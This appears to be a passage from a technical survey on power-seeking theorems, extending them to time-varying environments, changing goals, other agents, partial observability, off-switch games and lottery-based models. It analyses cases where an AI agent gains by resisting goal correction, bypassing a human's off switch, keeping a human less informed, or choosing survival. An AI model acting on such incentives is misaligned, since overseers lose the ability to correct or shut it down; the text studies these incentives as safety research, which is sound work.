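### Adding the time to the state

*Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Allen, 2025) lets the transition probabilities depend on the number of steps taken so far. The best action in a state can then differ from one step to the next, so a policy needs a separate rule for each step. The standard fix is to replace each state s with pairs (t, s), where t is the time step. For example, "the bridge at step 3" and "the bridge at step 8" become different states. The transition probabilities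 between pairs then stay the same over time.

Suppose the player in the three-ending game can take the apple only until step 4. If goals don't depend on time and rewards are uniformly distributed, the fork's POWER is 2/3 at step 4 and 1/2 at step 5.

Chen and Allen prove that optimal policies still exist in environments that change over time, given finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards and enough discounting. But an agent that doesn't track the time step may not find them. In a gridworld with changing rules, ordinary Q-learning, which keeps one value estimate for each state and action, failed to learn the best routes, while versions with a separate estimate for each time step succeeded.

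The same fix works for an agent that keeps learning after deployment and so changes its own policy. Gunter and colleagues include the agent's memory in the state, so the policy is a fixed function again. They calculate that n adjustable 16-bit numbers split each state into 16ⁿ new ones, but the correct figure is 65,536ⁿ, because a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values. They think this growth may be acceptable, partly because the agent would never reach most of these states.

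A complete record of the past takes more memory than any other kind of record. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies based on the whole history as practically impossible when the process has no fixed end, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With two possible observations and four actions per step, there are more than a billion histories after ten steps. The paper's alternative is a summary that the agent updates by a fixed rule.

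Adding a clock to an environment changes it less than adding a full record does. With only a clock, two routes that reach the same place at the same step still lead to the same state. They never do with a full record, as in the example of the unread blog.

### What the larger model loses

An agent can visit each pair of time and state at most once. Even the ghost is no longer a terminal state, because "ghost at step 5" leads to "ghost at step 6". Theorem 6.13 and corollary 6.14, about where patient agents settle, therefore no longer apply. Krakovna and Kramar's result about shutdown doesn't apply either, because it counts only states with a discounted visit count above 1. A state that the agent visits once, at step k, has a count of at most γ^(k−1), which is never above 1.

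If the process never ends, there are infinitely many pairs. A goal that assigns values to them can have an infinite orbit, and "most of" an infinite orbit has no clear meaning. No published power-seeking theorem seems to cover environments whose rules change forever without a pattern.

A finite horizon keeps the number of state-time pairs finite. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) uses pairs up to step N and adds one "sink" state, where the process stays afterwards. This suits the paper's purpose but is useless for theorem 6.13, because every policy ends in the sink. All policies therefore have the same long-run average reward and are equally good for every goal. One can recover the result by instead keeping the process in whichever state it has reached at step N, so that the final states are terminal.

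The model also stays finite if the rules repeat in a cycle. If they depend on the hour of the day, a clock that restarts every 24 hours multiplies the number of states by 24. Staying with the ghost then becomes a loop through 24 states. Theorem 6.13 covers such loops, but corollary 6.14 covers only single states that lead back to themselves. The model can also stay finite if the rules eventually stop changing, because the clock can stop at that point.

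Ignoring the distant future matters less for agents that discount it. Chen and Allen prove that the optimal values in a model cut off at step H approach the true ones as H grows. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, ignoring everything after the first 460 steps changes a state's POWER by less than 0.01. One can therefore compare the POWER of two states in a finite model if the difference is larger than the error. This doesn't help at γ = 1, where the distant future has all the weight.

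### Goals that ignore the clock

An orbit over pairs of time and state includes goals in which the cherry has value only at step 7. Few of the goals people would give a machine are like that. If a forecaster counts only goals that don't depend on time, a swap of the ghost and the cherry must exchange their rewards at every step. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem allows for such restrictions, since it requires the permuted goals to belong to the set under consideration.

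The restriction makes orbits finite again but leaves fewer usable swaps. The environment must generally work the same way for both swapped states at every step, unless differences at separate steps cancel out in the total discounted time. An agent that maximises long-run average reward is less sensitive to such differences, because a temporary difference matters only if it permanently removes an option.

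The strength of the tendency also depends on whether rewards change over time. Suppose the player either stays with the ghost for ten steps or spends ten steps among the fruits, choosing between cherry and apple at each step. If each outcome's reward is drawn once, uniformly between 0 and 1, and then stays fixed, the fruits give more total reward with probability 2/3. If every outcome's reward is drawn again independently at each step, the probability is about 0.92. In that case, the player among the fruits collects the higher of two new rewards at each step, which averages 2/3 compared with 1/2 for the ghost, and over ten steps chance seldom outweighs this difference.

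### An option that may close

In an example made for this text, the apple may disappear before the player gets to it. It remains with probability s, while the ghost and the cherry always remain. The player is very patient and sees at the fork whether the apple is still there.

Going right is worth the better fruit if the apple is available, and the cherry otherwise. With uniform rewards, these average 2/3 and 1/2. As in the discounting examples, the probability that right is optimal equals the average value of going right:

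s × 2/3 + (1 − s) × 1/2 = 1/2 + s/6

If the apple disappears with probability 0.1 at each of ten steps, the probability s that it is still there at the end is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and going right is optimal with probability 0.56.

For the utilities 10, 5 and 0, lowering s changes which direction is better in only one of the six assignments. When the apple has 10, the ghost 5 and the cherry 0, going right is worth 10s, which is less than the ghost's 5 once s falls below 1/2. Going right is then better in three of the six assignments instead of four.

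| Steps before arrival | Chance that the apple is still there | Probability that right is optimal | Vote for 10, 5 and 0 (right : left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 4:2 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 4:2 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 3:3 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 3:3 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 3:3 |

At least as many assignments still favour right as favour left, whatever the value of s, because the certain cherry is an exact copy of the certain ghost and the swap argument therefore still applies. The two-to-one guarantee needs a second copy, and the apple is no longer one. Even at s = 0.9, the assignments split 3:3 for the utilities 10, 9.5 and 0. With uniform rewards, a share s of orbits still splits 4:2 and the rest split 3:3, which gives the same average of 1/2 + s/6.

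This protection depends on the cherry always being available. Suppose instead that each fruit independently remains available with probability 0.9, and the player meets the ghost if both are gone. The one-to-one guarantee then also fails, for the same goals as it does with the player who sometimes fumbles the fruit. If one fruit is worth 0 and the other fruit and the ghost are each worth 1, going right is worth 0.91, less than meeting the ghost.

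If the fruits disappear together and leave something worth 0, going right is optimal with probability 2s/3. This is the formula for the corridor without rewards, with s in place of γ^(k−1). So the risk that everything at the end of a route will vanish has the same effect as impatience, and it reverses the tendency when s is below 3/4.

Change can also add options. If both fruits are certain and a third fruit appears with probability q before the player arrives, the probability that going right is optimal rises to 2/3 + q/12. Whether change weakens or strengthens the tendency depends on which options it affects.

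### Goals that change

An agent may also expect its goal to change, for instance because its designers will correct it. One can treat the current goal as part of the agent's memory and add it to the state, but this does not specify what the agent is trying to achieve. It might try to satisfy whatever goal it has at each moment, or judge the future entirely by its present goal.

Turner's thesis includes a model of the first kind, a game in which a human knows the objective from the start but tells the AI only later. The AI does best by maximising its expected performance over the objectives it considers plausible. In the three-ending game, suppose the player will learn its goal at the fork, and until then treats the endings' rewards as independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Going right is worth 2/3 on average and going left 1/2, so the player always goes right.

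The two averages are the POWER of the fork and of the ghost. Here the agent itself is unsure of its goal, which gives it a reason to maximise POWER, whereas a forecaster who is unsure of an agent's goal uses POWER to describe the agent's situation. Thorstad's objection that permuted goals are "motivationally inert" doesn't apply, because the other possible goals influence the agent's choice. The agent no longer has this reason to maximise POWER if it learns its goal only after picking a fruit.

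Such an agent avoids irreversible steps in general, including shutting down too early, but it isn't necessarily hostile to shutdown itself. If it could wait at the start for its instructions, it would, because waiting would keep all three endings available, and the best of the three has an average value of 3/4.

Turner regards some of this caution as desirable. A factory robot with a badly specified goal might break expensive equipment, and correcting the goal afterwards would not undo the damage. Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing its ability to complete auxiliary tasks. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, and is meant to discourage both the pursuit of power and irreversible damage. In experiments, the method produced cautious but effective behaviour, even when the auxiliary tasks were randomly generated.

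An agent that gives no weight to its successor's goals has different incentives. Suppose that with probability q, a fresh random goal replaces the player's goal at the fork. The successor then picks each fruit with probability 1/2, so from the player's present point of view, going right is worth only the average of the two fruits. Going left is safe, because no later goal can undo it. With uniform rewards, the probabilities that right is optimal are:

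| Chance that the goal changes, q | Agent cares about whichever goal it will have | Agent cares only about its present goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1/2 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

The last column follows the formula 2/3 − q/6, which also applies to an apple that closes with probability q. But the effect on orbits is worse, because the player can no longer be sure of getting the cherry. For the utilities 10, 8 and 0, four of the six assignments favour left once q is above 0.4.

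This second agent also has a reason to prevent the change. If it could lock in its goal before reaching the fork, going right would be worth q/6 more on average. This is a numerical example of Bostrom's claim that agents tend to protect their final goals. An agent can therefore have less reason to keep its options open and more reason to resist correction. These calculations cover only one small game, and there seems to be no published power-seeking theorem for agents whose goals change as they act.

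### Other agents that adapt

Other agents cause no difficulty if each follows a fixed policy, because their behaviour is then part of the environment's rules. If they learn, those rules change over time. It is a more serious problem for the swap argument if they respond to the agent's goal.

If an opponent knows the player's goal and closes off the better fruit, going right is worth only the worse fruit. Its value averages 1/3, and going right is optimal with probability 1/3. Of the six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0, two favor going right and four don't. The one-to-one guarantee fails even though the fruits are interchangeable, because its proof assumes that the environment stays the same when the goal changes. Here, swapping two rewards changes which fruit the opponent closes off.

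The tendency returns when there are more fruits. If an opponent can block only the best of n fruits, the agent can still take the second best, whose reward averages (n − 1)/(n + 1) when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. This average is 0.5 for three fruits and about 0.82 for ten. A wide range of options can therefore protect an agent against an opponent who can block only a few of them.

In a 2021 forum post, Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, extended POWER to games in which all players move once, at the same time. Each player has a goal drawn from a known distribution. A player's POWER is the average, over the player's possible goals, of the best expected reward available while the other players' strategies stay fixed. Turner had first considered measuring what a player could achieve if everyone else did their best to prevent it, but decided this wasn't quite right.

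The main result is that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the sum of the players' POWER is at least that total. The two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing strategy alone. This follows because each player's POWER is at least the reward that player expects from their current strategy, and those expected rewards add up to the total. Any excess comes from players who could have done better with a different strategy.

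Two players each show a coin. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins and has POWER 1. The second loses, but could win by showing tails, and so also has POWER 1. If both choose heads or tails at random, neither can do better than 0 on average, and the total POWER falls from 2 to 0.

Stavrianos suggests that POWER becomes scarcer as agents improve, because they leave fewer mistakes for others to exploit. The theorem guarantees only that total POWER is lowest at a Nash equilibrium, so the total can still rise as a player improves. In the coin game, if the first player chooses at random and the second shows heads 60% of the time, total POWER is 0.2. If the first player improves by always showing heads, the total rises to 1.2. Constant-sum games also make the players' interests as opposed as possible.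 *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, a follow-up from the same year, offers only a hypothesis about how the scarcity of POWER relates to the alignment of agents' goals in general.

Because the definition holds the other players' strategies fixed, an extra option can never lower a player's POWER, even though it can harm a player whose opponents adapt. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each would like the other to swerve. Turner notes that a driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel can force the other to give way, and says that the definition doesn't cover this kind of power. Suppose a driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 2 if both swerve and 0 for a crash. A driver who can only go straight then gets 3, because a sensible opponent swerves. If both drivers keep their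 steering wheels and choose independently, they average 1.5 each in the symmetric equilibrium.

One-move games also leave out the choice of whether to keep options open for later, which is central to the original theorems. Stavrianos planned an extension to games with many steps. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) shows how to compute a long-term measure of human power, either by working backwards from the end or by training several agents together. But the measure is intended as an objective for AI systems, not as a way to count the goals that favour power-seeking. No published theorem seems to show that most goals favour keeping options open when other agents adapt over many steps.

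The closest evidence comes from simulations. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents in a maze of 31 cells and gave them independent goals. One agent, standing for a human, learned first and then stopped learning. The other, standing for a powerful AI, then learned the best response to the human's fixed policies. For every combination of positions, Harris and simonsdsuo calculated both agents' POWER and measured how the two values were correlated:

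| | Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents block each other | −0.45 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, so positions that gave one agent high POWER tended to give the other low POWER, even though their goals were unrelated. Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, since both lost options when they stood next to each other, but worse for far-sighted agents, because the AI could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The AI's POWER began to reflect this possibility fairly abruptly, somewhere above γ = 0.9.

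In the top row, the agents can share a cell, so they never get in each other's way. The AI can still lower the human's reward by moving, because each agent's reward depends on both positions. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, the AI's position would make no difference to the human in this version. The human also never adapts to the AI, so the human's low POWER near the dead end reflects an outdated plan. A human who could also learn might stay out of the corridor.

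## Agents that see only part of the environment

So far, the agent has always known which state it was in, even when its environment changed. Most real machines don't always know this. A robot in an office building may have a perfect floor plan and still be unable to tell which corridor it is in.

The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP as an MDP with a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each one, depending on the agent's last action and the resulting state. The agent knows all the rules but sees only the observations.

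### From hidden states to beliefs

An agent that reacts only to its latest observation does the same thing in every state that looks the same. To do better, it needs memory. It only has to remember a belief state, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, because this contains all the useful information from its past.

After taking action a and receiving observation o, the agent replaces its old belief b with a new belief b′:

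b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × [sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)] / P(o | b, a)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by the factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent is in a row of four squares with a wall at each end. The third square from the west is the goal, and the other three look identical. At first the agent thinks it is equally likely to be in any of those three. It then tries to move east twice, with a 10% chance each time of going west instead, and doesn't see the goal after either move. Its probabilities for squares one, two and four are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 after the first move, and 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74 after the second. The agent has learned that it is probably east of the goal, even though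 every square it saw looked the same.

One can treat the belief states as the states of a new MDP. After an action, each possible observation leads to a new belief, and the probability of that transition is the probability of the observation. The reward of a belief is the average of the states' rewards, weighted by the probability the belief gives each state. This "belief MDP" is fully observed, because the agent always knows its own beliefs, and an optimal policy for it is also optimal for the original problem.

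### Why the proofs do not carry over

The first difficulty in applying the power-seeking theorems directly to the belief MDP is that it usually has infinitely many states. Even with only two hidden states, the agent can assign the first any probability from 0 to 1, and each probability is a different state of the belief MDP.

An agent that starts with a known belief won't reach all of these, but it may still reach infinitely many. Suppose a player can watch a flickering sign whose readings are independent and correct 70% of the time. One reading makes the player 70% sure of what is behind a door. Two readings that agree make the player 84% sure, three 93% and four 97%, but no number of readings makes the player certain.

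Orbits are infinite here, as they are in environments whose rules never stop changing, so a majority can't be counted. There may also be no optimal policy. For example, a player who chooses between doors to maximise long-run average reward loses nothing by waiting for another reading, and a longer wait can always make the choice a little more reliable, but a player who waits forever never opens a door.

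Gunter and colleagues suggest approximating the belief MDP with a finite one, for example by giving the agent limited memory for storing beliefs. They also model an agent that is unsure of the environment's rules, such as whether a transition has probability 0.5 or 0.6. The model can include a copy of the environment for each possibility, and the agent is then unsure which copy it is in. Both methods can require a huge number of states, as can adding the agent's memory to the state.

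A finite approximation makes orbits finite again, but the swap argument still has a second problem. It exchanges two states and requires the agent to have the same options afterwards. When the agent can't see everything, its options depend on which states it can tell apart. If the ghost is in plain view and the cherry is behind an unmarked door, the player can reliably carry out the plan "go to the ghost" but not "go to the cherry". Swapping the two states therefore turns an available plan into an unavailable one.

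### Lotteries instead of states

Turner has argued that the theorems apply beyond MDPs, to any agent that assigns a utility to each outcome and chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility from a finite set of outcome lotteries. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent's actions produce these lotteries or how much the agent sees while acting. However, Turner and Tadepalli didn't see how to apply their retargetability theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

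The two statements are compatible because Turner's argument relies on finite sets. He assumes a fixed number of steps and finitely many actions and observations. A plan specifies an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive, so the number of plans is finite, and each plan produces one lottery. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³ plans, or about 10³⁰⁸.

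An infinite POMDP can have infinitely many outcomes and infinitely many lotteries. The retargetability theorem still holds, but proposition A.11, the main tool for showing that a way of choosing is retargetable, covers only finite sets of lotteries over finitely many outcomes.

Even in the finite case, the theorems require the larger set of lotteries to contain a copy of the smaller one, and chance can prevent this. An agent with incomplete information often faces uncertain outcomes even in a deterministic world, and the probabilities of those outcomes depend on how good its information is. The same problem arises for goals over whole observation histories, since hidden facts make those histories uncertain too.

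### Two unmarked doors

In an example made for this text, the cherry and the apple are behind two unmarked doors at the fork, and both arrangements are equally likely. The ghost is still in plain view on the left. Before choosing a door, the player sees a cue that correctly indicates which fruit is behind which door with probability q. The cue is useless at q = 1/2 and perfect at q = 1. The player is very patient and knows which fruit it prefers.

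A player who follows the cue gets the better fruit with probability q and the worse one otherwise. With uniform rewards, the better fruit averages 2/3 and the worse one 1/3. As in the earlier examples, the probability that right is optimal equals the average value of going right:

q × 2/3 + (1 − q) × 1/3 = (1 + q)/3

The probability falls smoothly from 2/3 when the cue is perfect to 1/2 when it is useless. The lotteries are the same as for the player who sometimes fumbles the fruit, so at q = 0.9 the probability is again 0.63.

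For the same reason, the guarantee for every orbit fails whenever q is below 1. With utilities 10, 10 and 0, left is the better choice in two of the three assignments, even if the cue is 99.9% reliable.

Relabelling the outcomes can't turn a guaranteed ghost into any of the right-hand lotteries, so the swap argument doesn't apply. Adding a third fruit behind a clearly marked door would restore the one-to-one guarantee, because the player could be certain of getting that fruit.

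The separate orbits show why the average changes so little when the guarantee fails. Suppose the three utilities are different, and rescale them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The player goes left if the ghost has the highest utility and right if it has the lowest. If the ghost has the middle utility, right is better only when q is greater than that utility. So the orbit favours right by four to two if the middle utility is below q, and left by four to two if it is above q.

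With uniform rewards, the middle utility is equally likely to be anywhere between the other two, so a share q of orbits favours right and the rest favour left. At q = 0.99, the majority has switched from right to left in only one orbit in a hundred.

| Reliability of the cue, q | Probability that right is optimal | Vote for 10, 5 and 0 (right : left) | Vote for 10, 8 and 0 | Vote for 10, 10 and 0 |
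|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 4:2 | 4:2 | 1:0, two ties |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 4:2 | 4:2 | 1:2 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 4:2 | 2:4 | 1:2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2:2, two ties | 2:4 | 1:2 |

Counting goals over beliefs can restore the guarantee, but it changes which goals belong to the same orbit. If q is 0.7 and the player never finds out which fruit it got, the two endings on the right of the belief MDP are "70% sure of the cherry" and "30% sure of the cherry". The player can reach either ending with certainty, so the swap argument works again.

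Suppose a goal gives 10 to the ghost, 10 to the cherry and 0 to the apple. The three final beliefs then have rewards of 10, 7 and 3, so the player goes left. Swapping the first two rewards gives the ghost 7 and the beliefs on the right 10 and 3, which requires the cherry to be worth 15.25 and the apple −2.25. The guarantee therefore pairs the original goal with one in which it matters much more which fruit the player gets. If a forecaster thinks all rewards lie between 0 and 10, that second goal isn't counted and the pairing fails.

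### Information as a source of options

When the cue is useless, the two doors are worth the same to the player and amount to a single option. A perfect cue makes them two options, even though the environment is unchanged. POWER can reflect this if it is defined as the best value the player can obtain using only its observations, averaged over goals. With uniform rewards, the fork's POWER is then (1 + q)/3, which equals the ghost's 1/2 when the cue is useless and rises to the original 2/3 when the cue is perfect.

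For a single goal, the value of information is the expected value of the best choice after receiving it, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. At the fork, the cue's value is (q − 1/2) times the difference between the fruits' rewards. Free information never has negative value for a single agent, because the agent can ignore it.

Under Turner and colleagues' definition of power, gathering information is power-seeking when it lets the agent achieve more, on average over goals, than its other available actions would. The information must bear on a choice the agent has yet to make. If the player learns where the cherry was only after meeting the ghost, and can no longer leave, the information gives it no power. The choice must also affect how well at least some goals are achieved, so information about the doors would add no power if the two fruits were worth the same under every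 goal.

Gathering information can also take time. Suppose there is no cue, but a player at the fork can use one step, without reward, to learn what is behind each door. With uniform rewards, examining the doors leads to a state with POWER 2/3, while opening one at random leads to an ending with POWER 1/2. Examining them therefore seeks more POWER at every discount rate γ above 0.

Examining the doors is optimal only when γ times the better fruit's reward exceeds the average of the two rewards. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, the probability of this is 2γ − 1 for γ above 1/2. Examining the doors is therefore optimal for 80% of goals at γ = 0.9, but for only 20% at γ = 0.6.

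Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a POMDP doesn't separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, because actions in general do both. A robot that stops to ask for directions arrives later, and one that crashes into a wall learns it is in a dead end. A forecaster therefore can't assume that an agent's search for information is separate from its search for power. This also applies to learners that don't know all the rules, such as the earlier agent that gained POWER by discovering hidden actions.

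### The off-switch game

An agent can also learn from a person's decision to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that wants to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
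- It can propose the action and wait, and the human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for this human's decision is never worse than the robot's other choices. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

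Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The difference of 2 is the value of the information in the human's decision.

Like the theorems about shutdown, this result depends on keeping options open. A robot that waits keeps both outcomes available until the human, who knows which is better, chooses between them. The robot benefits because it shares the human's goal. If the human's decision were unrelated to U, waiting would be worth a weighted average of acting and shutting down, which can't exceed the better of the two. The same is true if the robot's goal is unrelated to the human's decision. The game therefore gives no reason to expect an agent with an arbitrary goal to leave its off switch alone.

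Human error weakens the robot's reason to wait. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting in the numerical example is worth 8 − 10e, so the robot does better by bypassing a human who errs more than 20% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The robot's incentive to wait still grows with its uncertainty about U and shrinks as the human becomes less reliable. They give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

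*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches similar conclusions in a model where one player's moves can reveal information to the other. The robot never disables the switch if the human is fully rational. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences.

Other sources of information can also make the robot less willing to wait for the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might disable the switch, learn more about the human's preferences and then decide for itself. In the numerical example, suppose the human is wrong 15% of the time and the robot's own investigation would be wrong 5% of the time. Waiting for the human is then worth 6.5, but disabling the switch and investigating is worth 7.5, so the chance to gather information gives the robot a reason to avoid shutdown.

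### When the human and the AI know different things

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Chance selects a state, and the human and the AI each receive an observation that may reveal only part of it. The AI then acts, waits or switches itself off. If it waits, the human decides whether the action goes ahead. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action goes ahead. The human is perfectly rational, and waiting for the human's decision does not lower the payoff.

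Garber and colleagues study optimal policy pairs, the combinations of human and AI behaviour with the highest expected payoff. Their proposition 4.3 covers two extreme cases. If the AI's observation reveals nothing about the state beyond what the human's already does, there is an optimal pair in which the AI always waits. If the human's observation adds nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal pair in which the AI never waits, so even a perfectly rational human can be unnecessary to the decision.

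When each side knows something the other doesn't, the AI may have to bypass the human to get the best result. Garber and colleagues show this with a game in which an AI considers running some code to delete files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it has these payoffs:

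| Operating system (human sees this) | Legacy code (AI sees this) | Modern code (AI sees this) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human learns nothing about the code. Running it on version 1.0 is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0 the average is 2, so the human agrees. The expected payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

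The AI does better if it runs legacy code at once and waits for the human only when the code is modern. The human then refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the only optimal pair of policies, so an AI that maximises the shared payoff bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time.

Under this policy, the AI waits only when the code is modern, so the human can infer the code's type from being asked. If the AI could tell the human the type directly, the human could make every decision alone and achieve an expected payoff of 2, so bypassing the switch is partly a substitute for communication.

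One might therefore expect that a better-informed human would always make the AI more willing to wait. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the optimal AI always waits. The human refuses when the digit is 1 and agrees when it is 2, which gives an expected payoff of 1.

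If the human sees the full version number, the optimal AI runs code A at once and waits for the human only with code B. The human then refuses code B only on version 1.0, and the expected payoff rises to 4/3. Always waiting would now yield only 7/6, because the human couldn't tell which code it was and would also refuse the harmless code A on version 1.0. With the extra information, the code can run in every case except the one that loses 5, but only if the AI sometimes bypasses the human.

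Giving the AI more information can also make it wait less often. In the first file-deletion game, an AI that can't see the type of code can always wait without any loss, but one that can see it must sometimes act alone to get the best payoff. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the AI less information can also make it wait less often, so that isn't a reliable remedy either.

The effects of limited communication can be just as unpredictable. In some games, allowing the AI one additional message changes its optimal behaviour from always waiting to almost never waiting. More information or communication gives the pair new ways to coordinate, and the best of these may involve more waiting or less. But it never lowers the expected payoff of an optimal pair.

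That guarantee requires the human to take the AI's behaviour into account. If the human decides only from their own observation and infers nothing from being asked, giving them more information can lower the payoff. An AI that seeks the highest payoff could then have a reason to keep the human less informed. Garber and colleagues find that in this case, more information for the human can also make the AI wait less often, so that effect doesn't depend on the human interpreting the AI's choice as a message.

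A human who doesn't treat a request as a warning can also discourage an AI from asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that finds a damaged shelf its operator can't see. Taking an item from the shelf would be worth −840 to the operator, but it would be worth 430 if the shelf were sound. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so taking the item seems worth 49 on average, and they would let the robot continue even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot takes the item without asking, and the load falls.

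If the robot and the operator both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop it. Tong calculates that this would raise their expected payoff by 96, even if the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the operator has these priorities. Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn to recognise the danger by observing results or working out what the robot's requests mean.

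Garber and colleagues caution that bypassing the switch isn't necessarily bad for the human, since an optimal pair maximises the shared payoff. Bypassing it is more worrying if that payoff leaves out some of what the human cares about. They also leave open how often their examples would arise in practice.

Another way to make an AI defer is to change its goals. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) studies an adapted one-round version of the partially observable game. It proves that, in this version, a small set of utility functions is enough to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. Formally, the off switch works if the AI shuts down when it waits and the human chooses "off".

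## Results that do without the Markov decision process

Hidden information affects the power-seeking theorems by changing which lotteries over outcomes an agent can bring about. The philosophers Christian Tarsney and J. Dmitri Gallow start from such lotteries instead of deriving them from states and discounted rewards. Both ask what a rational agent with unknown goals would do, but they disagree about whether it would try to survive.

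### Power as a set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney places an agent at the start of a finite decision tree with at least three possible outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and may rank the outcomes in any way. Each strategy produces a lottery over the outcomes, and the agent can also randomise between strategies. With three outcomes, the possible lotteries form a triangle in which each corner represents getting one outcome for certain, and the lotteries available to the agent form a region of that triangle.

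Tarsney assumes that the agent's utility function comes from a distribution with three properties:

- Every assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as each of its rearrangements.
- No range of assignments has probability zero.
- Goals that value all outcomes equally have probability zero.

The first property lets us convert an orbit count into a probability. So if the agent breaks ties by tossing a coin, it has a 2/3 chance of going right in the three-ending game under every such distribution.

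Tarsney then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence. A ranking of situations is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it is certain to. The condition must hold for every distribution with the three properties. He tests four ways of ranking situations by power:

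| A situation has more power if its lotteries | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | more likely to choose it |
| surround the other's on every side | certain to choose it |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's, and more | at least as likely to choose it |
| surround a relabelled copy of the other's | more likely to choose it |

If the set of lotteries available in one situation surrounds the set available in another, the agent is certain to choose the first situation. It can always improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, without leaving the larger set.

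A relabelled copy guarantees less, as it does in Turner and colleagues' theorems, because the extra lotteries may not lead more players to choose the option that contains them. Suppose one option gives the ghost with probability 1/2, the cherry with 1/3 and the apple with 1/6. The other option lets the player either swap the ghost and cherry probabilities or lower the ghost to 1/6 and raise the cherry to 2/3. Players who prefer the cherry to the ghost take the second option, and those who prefer the ghost take the first. The extra lottery gives the first group a better chance of the cherry but doesn't make the group larger, so the odds between the two options stay even.

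Tarsney's argument that agents tend to choose survival uses the rankings without relabelling. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery over what happens without it. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival adds options and removes none. A random agent is then more likely to choose survival than destruction, and is certain to choose survival if its other options surround that lottery. Tarsney applies similar reasoning to free information and, more tentatively, to all-purpose resources such as money and energy.

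An agent may also take risks to gain power. Suppose an agent that is switched off gets each of the three endings with probability 1/3, while an agent that stays on can pick any of them. If the endings have utilities 10, 5 and 0, being off has an expected utility of 5 and staying on has a utility of 10. The agent would therefore accept an almost 50% chance of the worst ending to stay on.

Tarsney concedes that real choices rarely fit these rankings, because nearly every action closes off something that another would have left open.

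### Choices that no ranking can settle

Tarsney proves that no measure of power that ranks every pair of situations can be even weakly convergent. His counterexample for three outcomes is a choice between a veto and a boost. The veto lets the agent rule out one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. The boost lets it pick one outcome and get that one with probability 3/5 and each of the others with probability 1/5.

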